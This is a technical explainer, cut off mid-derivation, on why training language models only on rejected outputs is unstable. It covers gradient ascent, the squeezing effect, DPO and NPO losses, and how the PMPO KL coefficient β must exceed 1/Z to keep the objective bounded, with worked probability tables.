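# Training on rejected outputs alone: why it is unstable and how the strength of the KL penalty matters

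## What it means to train on rejected outputs, and what a KL penalty measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and produces its answers by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of ordinary text. In a later stage, called post-training, they adjust it to make its answers more useful, correct or safe, usually by training it on good examples or on pairs in which one answer is better than the other. In rejection-only training, the only labelled examples are rejected outputs, which are responses (or, for a robot, actions) that a person or an automatic check has marked as bad without supplying a better alternative.

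The natural use for a rejected output is to train the model to be less likely to repeat it. Without some restraint, this often ruins the model. A common restraint is a penalty on how far the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

### Why anyone would have only rejected outputs

Hard problems are one source of rejection-only data. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct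 on mathematics problems with sixteen attempts at each, and found that every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found no correct answer in 54.75% of 800 groups of four attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at grade-school word problems. That figure comes from a single run, and larger groups would fail less often. The run as a whole is not rejection-only, because other problems yield correct answers, but training has only wrong attempts to work with on the problems the model fails to solve.

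In safety training, another reason to use only rejected outputs is cost. According to Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, developers can collect harmful answers cheaply from user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), but often have to hire people to write good ones. Paying for pairs of good and bad answers doesn't guarantee clean data either. When Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, examined a dataset of human preferences, the supposedly good answers scored only marginally better on harmlessness than the bad ones, and a worrying number were toxic. A model that imitates such answers picks up some of the harm, so they decided to discard the good answers and keep the bad ones.

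Yao and colleagues acknowledge that bad examples alone contain no information about what a desirable answer looks like, so they set a lower goal. They count an unrelated reply or a meaningless string as a success if the alternative is a harmful answer. Few developers would ship a model that met only that standard. Yao and colleagues also train on ordinary, harmless prompts and answers to protect general performance, so their method is not strictly rejection-only.

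Finally, a model sometimes has to forget a particular text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists social security numbers and copyrighted novels among the things that models memorise, and cites European and Californian privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. The ideal remedy is to train a new model from scratch without that text. Since this is usually too expensive, researchers in machine unlearning try to bring the existing model closer to the one that retraining would have produced. They have the text to forget, but no examples of what the retrained model would write instead.

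Rejected outputs carry usable information. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of the Mistral-7B model to imitate correct answers to science questions and another to imitate wrong ones, then ranked candidate answers by the difference between the two copies' scores. Accuracy reached 81%, compared with 66% for the copy trained on correct answers alone and 60% for the original model. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred wrong answers, and the result was similar when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. However, this method can only rank answers it is given. The instability starts when training has to lower probabilities inside the model that writes the text, which this method never does.

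### Policies, logits and losses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x, written π(y | x).

Suppose a model must complete "The capital of Australia is", and only three answers are possible. Its final layer gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, of 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for Sydney, 0.24 for Canberra and 0.09 for Melbourne. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, lowering Sydney's logit raises the probabilities of the other two even if their logits don't change.

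Training works with the natural logarithms of these numbers, called log-probabilities, which are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A real answer consists of many tokens (words or fragments of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The log-probability of an outcome is zero when its probability is 1 and falls without limit as its probability approaches zero.

The prediction loss on an example is its negative log-probability. Ordinary training on "Canberra" starts with a loss of 1.41 and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the data contain only the fact that "Sydney" is wrong, the simplest procedure is to increase the loss on "Sydney", which is called gradient ascent. This lowers Sydney's probability from 0.67, but the label doesn't specify whether the lost probability should go to Canberra or to Melbourne.

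It also matters where the rejected output came from. Data are on-policy when the current policy generated them, and off-policy when they come from an older copy, another model or a person. As training makes a bad answer rarer, the answer appears less often in fresh on-policy samples, so training pushes its probability down less often, whereas a fixed dataset repeats the answer in every pass, however improbable it has become. Large training systems generate answers and update the model in parallel, so some answers are already slightly off-policy when they are used for training. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert treats this mismatch as a leading cause of instability in models that use tools over many turns.

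### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) · [log p(y) − log q(y)],

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average gap between the two log-probabilities, over outputs drawn from p. It equals zero only when p and q are identical. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q changes the result.

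In post-training, the two distributions are the policy being trained and the reference policy, a copy of the model from before training that developers either freeze or refresh from time to time. Suppose the reference policy has the probabilities from the Australian example, and training has cut Sydney to 0.01 and moved all the freed probability to Canberra.

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Term in KL(reference, policy) | Term in KL(policy, reference) |
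|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.67 | 0.01 | 2.82 | −0.04 |
| Canberra | 0.24 | 0.90 | −0.32 | 1.19 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | 1.15 |

KL(reference, policy), the forward KL, averages over the reference's outputs, so it grows large when the policy almost never produces something that the reference produces often. KL(policy, reference), the reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs, so it grows large when the policy often produces something that was rare under the reference. An answer that the policy now rarely produces adds very little to the reverse KL, which is why Sydney contributes almost nothing to the last column.

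In rejection-only training, a forward KL penalty discourages the very change the training is meant to make. The largest term in the forward KL, 2.82, comes from lowering the probability of "Sydney", the answer being rejected. KL divergence doesn't take into account which answers are labeled good or bad, so a penalty based on it discourages removing bad answers as well as losing good ones.

Suppose the freed probability had all gone to Melbourne instead, leaving Canberra at 0.24 and raising Melbourne to 0.75. The forward KL would then be 2.63 rather than 2.50, and the reverse KL 1.55 rather than 1.15. Both penalties are smaller when the probability goes to the answer that was already likelier under the reference, which partly makes up for the information that a rejected label lacks. How much this helps depends on how good the reference is. If the original model had ranked Melbourne above Canberra,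 the penalty would have favoured the wrong city.

Textbooks often say that forward KL keeps a policy spread over everything the reference does, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few likely outputs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes them this way and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning with a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. This rule of thumb may be of limited use for language models. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites a re-examination which found that the spread of outputs depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the size of the rewards relative to the reference's probabilities.

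Developers can't sum over every possible answer, so they estimate the divergence from samples. For reverse KL, they draw answers from the policy, compute each answer's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and average the differences. For forward KL, they must draw the answers from the reference model.

### The coefficient β

A KL penalty enters the training objective with a weight, the KL coefficient β. The standard form, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to maximise

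average reward − β · KL(policy, reference).

They give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward is trustworthy, and it prevents the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. If r(x, y) is the reward, the policy that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Give "Sydney" a reward of −1 and the other cities 0. With β = 10 the best policy still answers "Sydney" 65% of the time. With β = 1 the figure is 43%, and with β = 0.1 it is below 0.01%, while Canberra and Melbourne share the remainder at 73% and 27%, the same ratio as under the reference. That last result is what someone with only rejected outputs would hope for: the bad answer gone, and everything else in proportion. But it describes the exact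 optimum of an objective with a bounded reward. Gradient ascent on the prediction loss has no such bound, and a real training run takes finite steps from a limited sample.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reverse KL is the usual penalty in training on human feedback. Several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty; Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 in a lecture. Those recipes also reward correct answers, so their success without a penalty is weak evidence about training that has no correct answers to reward.

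### Direct preference optimization, and what remains without the chosen answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is the standard method when the data come in pairs: for a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. It starts from the formula for the best policy above. Solving that formula for the reward gives β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. No separate model of the reward is then necessary, and the loss for one pair is

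L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks once the pair is in the right order by a wide margin.

Delete the chosen answer's term and the loss becomes

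log( 1 + [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]^β ).

Duan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both arrive at this expression. Duan and colleagues dismiss it because it only minimises the probability of bad answers, which risks destroying the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 2/β and propose it as a remedy for that destruction. Both would accept that the expression no longer raises the probability of a named alternative, and that the reference policy now enters only through its probability for the rejected answer. The loss therefore has the same value whether the probability taken from Sydney goes to Canberra, to Melbourne or to a string of punctuation marks.

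The letter β means different things in these papers. For Rafailov and colleagues, it begins as the weight on a reverse KL penalty and carries over into the DPO loss, which has no separate penalty term. In PMPO, the method in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), β is the weight on a forward KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues call their β an inverse temperature; it is the exponent in the expression above and multiplies no KL term. Duan and colleagues use β for the model's own samples and a separate α for the rejected answer. Lambert sometimes writes the KL coefficient as λ in his textbook.

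From here on, plain β means the weight on an explicit KL penalty, and β_NPO means the exponent used by Zhang and colleagues. Even among explicit penalties, a value of β from one paper does not carry over to another that uses the opposite KL direction. In the table's example, β = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.25 with forward KL and 0.57 with reverse KL for the same change in behaviour.

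## What happens when rejected outputs are pushed down with no restraint

Gradient ascent on a rejected output has no β, reference policy or penalty, only a step size. A short calculation shows how one step changes the probabilities, and most of the problems with rejection-only training follow from that change.

### One step on the logits

Suppose the policy chooses among several outputs with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and output r is the rejected one. Its log-probability is

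log p_r = z_r − log Σ e^(z_k),

with the sum running over all outputs. A small increase in z_r raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p_r times that amount. A small increase in any other logit z_j leaves the first term alone and raises the second by p_j times that amount. The prediction loss, −log p_r, therefore has the gradient p_r − 1 at the rejected logit and p_j at each of the others. Gradient ascent with step size η moves every logit along this gradient:

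- the rejected logit falls by η · (1 − p_r);
- every other logit z_j rises by η · p_j.

When training lowers the probability of a rejected output, the probabilities of the other outputs rise by the same total amount. Each output's current probability determines its share of that rise, so the outputs that were already likely gain the most, whether or not they are good.

This objective has no optimum, because the log-probability of the rejected output can fall forever. Only ratios matter, so cutting the probability from 0.5 to 0.0005 improves the objective as much as cutting it from one in a million to one in a billion. The first cut might help a user a good deal and the second doesn't help at all, but gradient ascent pushes equally hard for both.

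On a fixed dataset, the push also gets stronger as the rejected answer becomes less likely. Training on a good answer raises its logit by η · (1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Training on a rejected answer lowers its logit by η · (1 − p) too, but p is now falling, so the factor 1 − p grows from 0.1 when the answer has a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. With fresh on-policy samples, the average push is p_r · (1 − p_r), which fades as the answer becomes rare.

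### Three outputs, one of them rejected

Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is the rejected one, and the step size is 1. The first step adds 0.5 to A's logit and 0.3 to B's, and subtracts 0.8 from C's. Repeating the procedure gives the following.

| Steps taken | A | B | C | Log-probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.307 | 0.068 | −2.69 |
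| 2 | 0.724 | 0.259 | 0.017 | −4.10 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.183 | 0.003 | −5.69 |
| 4 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.001 | −7.40 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.0001 | −9.24 |

No label marked B as bad. Removing C and keeping A and B in their original ratio would have raised B to 0.375. Instead, B gains slightly on the first step, is below its starting point after the second, and has lost five-sixths of its probability after the fifth. From the second step to the fifth, A gains 0.224 while C has only 0.017 left to lose, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B. The training objective, in the last column, falls faster with every step, so anyone watching only that would think the run was going well.

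This happens because A's logit rises more than B's at each step. The gap between them widens by η · (p_A − p_B), and the wider gap makes the next increase larger. A smaller step size slows this down but doesn't change the outcome. The next section repeats the same example with a KL penalty.

It is possible to say exactly which outputs lose. An output's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. For a small step, this means that the log-probability of any output i other than the rejected one changes by

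η · (p_i + p_r − Σ p_k²).

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are the same output, and it is large when the policy concentrates on a few outputs. An output gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the rejected output exceeds this sum. At the start, B and the rejected output C have a combined probability of 0.5 and the sum is 0.38, so B gains. After one step, their combined probability is 0.375 and the sum is 0.49, so B begins to lose probability.

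Rejecting a likely output is much less harmful, at least at first. In the Australian example from the previous section, one step against "Sydney" lowers its probability from 0.67 to 0.54 and raises Canberra's to 0.35 and Melbourne's to 0.11. A later section describes a case where training on wrong answers keeps a model's outputs diverse for related reasons.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a softmax classifier with fixed input features, a single step of gradient ascent always lowers the probability of the rejected output and always raises that of the most likely alternative. This follows from the logit changes above, because only the rejected logit falls and no logit rises more than that of the most likely alternative.

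They describe trends without guarantees for the outputs in between. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated, and stronger still when the rejected output is already improbable. The formula for small steps is consistent with these trends, since a concentrated policy has a large sum of squared probabilities and an improbable rejected output adds almost nothing to p_i + p_r.

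A classifier with 50 classes illustrated the trends. When all the classes were about equally likely, rejecting one spread its probability evenly over the rest. When a handful of classes held most of the probability and the likeliest was rejected, its probability went to the others in the handful, and the remaining classes barely changed. Rejecting a class with a probability of about one in 100,000 was damaging. The top class gained, and every other class lost heavily, including some that had been fairly likely.

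Ren (2025) gives an intuition for the damaging case in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work. An output's probability is its exponentiated logit divided by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all outputs. Training can lower this probability by decreasing the numerator or increasing the denominator, and the quickest way to increase the denominator is to increase its largest term.

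A language model is usually close to the damaging case, because at every token it applies a softmax over a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 entries, only a few of which make sense at that point. However, Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a single softmax with fixed features. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect builds up over whole answers in a network whose features also change.

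### What happened to language models under DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They drew 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated prompts, and strings of random words.

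The chosen answers became less likely as training went on, after at most a brief early rise. The rejected answers' probability fell faster, so the gap widened and the DPO loss improved, but everything else that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely too. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in each chosen answer and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen during ordinary training on good examples, from −130 to −90.

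The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, or even a grammatical one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO runs, and Ren's thesis includes a reply that thanks the user over and over. This explanation is plausible, but they give only examples and don't report how often the repetition occurred.

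A falling log-probability for the chosen answer is also weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, because most prompts have many good answers and the chosen one is a single sample. In the same study, a Qwen1.5-1.8B model trained for four epochs with DPO beat its earlier version in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 64% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Ren accepts that changes in a model's confidence are a poor guide to its abilities.

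Ren addresses a more technical objection in the thesis. Suppose training pushes one token up and another down with equal strength in the same context. The upward push alone would lower every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, and the downward push alone would raise every other logit by the same amounts. These side effects cancel, leaving one logit higher, one lower and the rest unchanged, so there should be no squeezing. Ren replies that the side effects cancel completely only for the first token. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, and the effects cancel less and less.

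To test this, Ren trained a small model with 16 possible tokens on random sequences. Upward pushes alone made its predictions flatter, while equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made them more concentrated. So pairing reduces the squeezing without removing it. Rejection-only training has no upward push to offset the downward one, even at the first token. Plain gradient ascent also lacks DPO's shrinking weight, so DPO is a gentler test than unrestrained training on rejected outputs. The section on negative preference optimization covers collapse in unlearning runs, where researchers did use plain gradient ascent.

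### Rejected answers that were already improbable

If squeezing is worst for improbable answers, the source of the rejected answers matters a great deal. The policy would hardly ever produce many of the answers written by people or other models. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on the model's own fresh samples. They also trained a model to imitate the chosen answers for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO. The longer the imitation lasted, the faster the probabilities of all the tracked answers fell during DPO. Longer imitation makes the rejected answers less likely and the whole distribution more concentrated, so the result is consistent with the theory but can't separate the effects of these two changes.

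As a remedy, they trained the model before DPO to imitate the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would push down answers the model was already likely to give. They tried this on Qwen1.5-1.8B and had the two AI judges compare the resulting model's answers to about 1,000 test prompts with those of a model trained the usual way.

| Epochs of DPO | Remedy preferred, GPT-3.5 | Remedy preferred, Claude 3 Haiku |
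|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The remedy made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, though the judges disagree about how much better. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate replies from the comparison, so the results don't reflect any change in repetition, which the remedy was partly meant to prevent. They report that repetition became less common but did not disappear.

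With rejection-only training, this remedy first teaches the model to imitate the outputs the developer wants to prevent. This does little harm if they are slightly clumsy answers, but if they are dangerous instructions, the developer is teaching the model to give them and relying on the next stage to undo it. Ren acknowledges the risk and suggests training on a range of acceptable alternatives instead, but a developer who has only rejected outputs has no such alternatives.

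The remedy also did less well in a later test. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared it with several other methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The paper's own method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the answer becomes improbable. One version of the gate depends on the average probability of the answer's tokens (a geometric mean) and falls to one half when that average falls to 0.10. The other depends only on the answer's least likely tokens. The table gives changes in log-probability from the start of preference training.

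| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Growth in the gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| Imitating rejected answers, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gated DPO, average of tokens | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

Under plain DPO, the rejected answers fell by 26.35, and the unrelated answers fell by about as much. Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the fall in unrelated answers but not in chosen ones. Gating almost eliminated both falls, but it also produced a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers.

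The IPO and Cal-DPO rows are the most informative about what goes wrong. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each answer's log-probability relative to the reference policy. These fixed targets prevented most of the damage, even though neither method checks whether a rejected answer is already improbable. This suggests that the lack of an optimum in the unrestrained objective matters at least as much as the squeezing on any single step.

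Part of the benefit of gating would not carry over to rejection-only training. In DPO, pushing the rejected answer down shrinks the weight on the whole pair, which also weakens the push that raises the chosen answer. Mouiche and Bahi point out that the gate delays this, so the chosen answer keeps rising for longer. Their second gate never cuts the rejected term below 44% of its normal strength, however improbable the rejected answer becomes, and the chosen answers still gained. Rejection-only training has no chosen answer to raise, so gating would only weaken the downward push.

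The effect varied a lot between models. On the same Anthropic-HH data, DPO lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised it slightly in LLaMA-7B. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference, and a method that looks safe on one model may be unsafe on another. Mouiche and Bahi also had AI judges compare the models' answers. The gated versions won between 52% and 69% of the time, but the test used only 30 prompts, too few to settle whether limiting the drop in log-probability improves the answers.

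Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, had already tried a similar idea on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. Their method, cooling-weighted DPO, pushes a wrong caption down less as the caption's average token log-probability falls. After ordinary DPO, the model often put more than 80% of its probability on a single next token, compared with 50–60% under their method. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO, but stayed at 0.08–0.10 with the cooling weight. On CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, the full method scored 142.6 and DPO scored 136.9.

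Most of that improvement seems to come from parts of the method other than the cooling weight, which the abstract names as the main cause. Replacing the weight with a constant lowered the score by only about one CIDEr point, while leaving out an earlier stage of training lowered it by five. In that stage, the model imitates good captions, with an added penalty on bad ones. The paper describes the penalty as keeping bad captions from becoming too improbable, but the formula pushes a bad caption's probability down until its loss reaches a set threshold, and then stops. If the experiments followed the formula, this is another case in which a downward push with an end point did well.

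### Why a network is worse than a table

So far the only link between outputs has been the softmax. If a policy were a large table, with a separate row of logits for every prompt, rejecting an answer to one prompt could not affect any other prompt. A network computes all its logits from the same weights. One small step of gradient ascent against a rejected answer y_r changes the log-probability of any other answer y′, to the same prompt or a different one, by roughly

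−η · ⟨∇log π(y′), ∇log π(y_r)⟩,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the network's weights and the brackets for the inner product. If the changes to the weights that would make y′ likelier are similar to those that would make y_r likelier, the inner product is positive and y′ falls too.

Mouiche and Bahi derive the corresponding expression for the chosen answer in DPO. It contains the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient minus that gradient's inner product with the rejected answer's gradient. The chosen answer's probability falls whenever the inner product is larger than the squared length. Rejection-only training has no squared-length term for a good answer, so any positive inner product with the rejected answer's gradient lowers the good answer's probability.

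Ren and Sutherland observed this with paraphrases. Paraphrases of the rejected answers fell in probability faster than paraphrases of the chosen ones, even though the training data contained neither. They also measured how strongly training on one kind of response affected another, and found that the responses ChatGPT had written all influenced each other, regardless of what they said. If that holds for rejection as well, pushing down a bad answer in a polished style will also push down good answers in the same style.

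Such side effects are small for any one pair of answers, but they accumulate. In a dataset of 5,000 pairs, training directly raises each chosen answer's probability once per epoch, but also exposes that answer to side effects from 4,999 rejected answers to other prompts. Ren argues that their combined effect, including squeezing, eventually lowers the probability of the chosen answers.

The overlap is especially large in mathematics, because a wrong solution often consists mainly of correct steps. In one of Ren's examples, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly but drops 29 when comparing two lists, and so answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO assigns the same negative score to every token in that solution, including the many that also appear in correct ones. Ren tested the effect with eight attempts at each of 40 problems and a single enlarged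 training step. On most problems, the correct solutions gained more probability when training ignored the wrong attempts than when it used them.

Ignoring wrong attempts is still a poor choice. Over a full training run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, standard GRPO averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, while training on correct attempts alone averaged 39.8%. Ren and collaborators reached 41.9% by weakening the downward push on those tokens in wrong solutions whose gradients overlapped most with those of correct solutions. These differences are small. The method also needs correct solutions to compare against, so it can't help on problems where every attempt fails.

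## Adding a KL penalty: the PMPO objective and what its coefficient does

Gradient ascent goes wrong because it never stops pushing down the probability of rejected outputs, and because the freed probability goes mostly to outputs that are already likely. A KL penalty can fix both problems if its coefficient is large enough. In PMPO, the penalty follows from the derivation, so we can work out how large the coefficient should be. Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind first presented the method under the title *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*. PMPO stands for preference-based MPO, after an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation.

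### Deriving the objective

Let p(S | y) be the chance that a labeller accepts output y. This chance is 0 or 1 for hard labels, such as those from a program that checks answers, but can lie anywhere in between when human labellers disagree. The aim is a policy with a high acceptance rate, which is the average of p(S | y) over the policy's own outputs. Every quantity below depends on the prompt, which the formulas omit for brevity.

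Expectation-maximization replaces this aim with an easier one. For any distribution q over outputs,

log(acceptance rate of π) = Σ q(y) · log[π(y) · p(S | y) / q(y)] + KL(q, π(· | S)),

where π(· | S) is the distribution of the policy's accepted outputs. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the log of the acceptance rate.

The expectation step picks the q that makes this bound exact when π is the reference policy. That q is the distribution of the reference's accepted outputs:

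q(y) = π_ref(y) · p(S | y) / (1 − Z).

Let Z be the rejected share, the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that the labeller rejects. Suppose again that outputs A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and that the labeller always rejects C. Then Z is 0.2, and q is 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B and zero for C.

The maximization step keeps q fixed and trains the policy to raise the bound. Only one part of the bound depends on the policy, so training maximizes Σ q(y) · log π(y), which is ordinary imitation of accepted outputs. The bound was exact at the reference, so if training raises it, the log of the acceptance rate rises by at least as much. The improved policy can then become the new reference for another round.

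This still requires accepted outputs. To remove that requirement, Abdolmaleki and colleagues write the chance of acceptance as one minus the chance of rejection. The imitation objective then splits in two:

Σ q(y) · log π(y) = [1/(1 − Z)] · Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y) − [Z/(1 − Z)] · Σ t(y) · log π(y),

where t is the distribution of the reference's rejected outputs. The first sum runs over everything the reference produces, and it equals −KL(π_ref, π) plus a constant, because the reference's own log-probabilities don't change during training. Dividing both parts by Z/(1 − Z) gives

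J(π) = −Σ t(y) · log π(y) − (1/Z) · KL(π_ref, π).

The first term is gradient ascent on rejected outputs, and the second is a forward KL penalty with a weight of 1/Z.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues present the division as a simplification. It changes nothing for a single prompt, but a network learns from many prompts, and the division changes how much each one counts. Every prompt's imitation term has the same weight before the division and a weight of (1 − Z)/Z after it. That weight is 9 for an easy prompt with a tenth of its outputs rejected and 0.11 for a hard prompt with nine-tenths rejected, so the easy prompt counts 81 times as much.

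### One coefficient for every prompt

It makes sense for the weight to depend on the prompt. If most of the reference's outputs are bad, the penalty should be weak enough for training to remove most of what the reference does. If only a few are bad, it should be strong enough to keep the rest in place. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and then replace 1/Z with a single constant β for the sake of simplicity:

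J(π) = −Σ t(y) · log π(y) − β · KL(π_ref, π).

A constant may also work better in practice because estimates of 1/Z from a few samples are noisy. With four sampled answers to a prompt, the estimate is 4 if one is bad and 2 if two are. Weights that vary this much could do more harm than a constant that is somewhat wrong for every prompt.

*NFT* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, keeps the dependence on the prompt. It similarly treats the reference as a mixture of its correct and wrong answers, so the distribution of either kind can be computed from the mixture, the proportions and the distribution of the other kind. *NFT* uses this to express the distribution of wrong answers in terms of the policy being trained, and fits that expression to the wrong answers. It takes the proportions from the share of correct answers to each question.

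### How large β has to be

Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't state the threshold derived here, but it follows from their objective by arithmetic. Writing out the KL divergence and dropping the constant gives

J(π) = Σ [β · π_ref(y) − t(y)] · log π(y).

Each output's log-probability now has a single coefficient, the part in square brackets. If the coefficient is positive, lowering that output's probability towards zero makes the objective worse without limit, so training will stop lowering it at some point. If the coefficient is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective without limit, as in plain gradient ascent. The objective therefore has an upper bound only if no output has a negative coefficient.

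With hard labels, a rejected output's share of the rejected distribution is π_ref(y)/Z, where Z is the fraction of the reference's outputs that the labeller rejects. The output's coefficient is π_ref(y) · (β − 1/Z), which is negative when β is below 1/Z. This threshold is at least 1, since Z can't exceed 1. It is 2 if the labeller rejects half of the reference's outputs and 10 if it rejects a tenth.

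With β above 1 and at or above the threshold, the best policy is

π(y) = [β · π_ref(y) − t(y)] / (β − 1).

Every accepted output is then β/(β − 1) times as likely as under the reference, whatever the value of Z. At β = 2, its probability doubles. The table shows the effect for prompts of different difficulty.

| Rejected share Z | Threshold 1/Z | Acceptance rate under the reference | Best acceptance rate at β = 2 |
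|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 90% | No optimum |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1% | 2% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

No constant suits all of these prompts, because a value that protects the easy ones leaves most of the bad outputs in place on the hard prompts. At β = 10, a hard prompt's acceptance rate would rise only from 10% to 11%.

The bottom row matters for problems on which every attempt fails. If the reference can't produce an acceptable output, its rejected outputs have the same distribution as all its outputs. For any β above 1, the best policy is then the reference itself, so PMPO can't find a good answer that the reference never gives.

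Refreshing the reference helps when good answers are rare but possible. With β = 2 and perfect training in each round, an acceptance rate of 1% would double to 2%, then 4%, and reach 64% after six rounds. The rejected share is then 0.36 and the threshold is 2.8, so β = 2, which was more than strong enough at the start, is now too weak. Developers can avoid this by ranking each batch of samples and rejecting the worse half, which keeps Z at one half. Most of the PMPO experiments produced their labels this way.

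When labellers reject some outputs only part of the time, the threshold for β is the highest rejection rate of any output divided by the average rejection rate. If they reject the worst output 80% of the time and outputs on average 50% of the time, β needs to be at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues give looser guidance on their poster for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, where they say the derivation suggests a β of at least 1 for learning from negative feedback alone. The threshold is that low only when the labeller rejects every output. A developer who follows this advice on a prompt where half the outputs are bad can still have an objective with no upper bound.

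### The three-output example with a penalty

An objective without a bound doesn't always lead to collapse. To see what happens below the threshold, it helps to follow the logits. Under the PMPO objective, the logit of output j changes at the rate

β · π_ref(j) + (1 − β) · π(j) − t(j).

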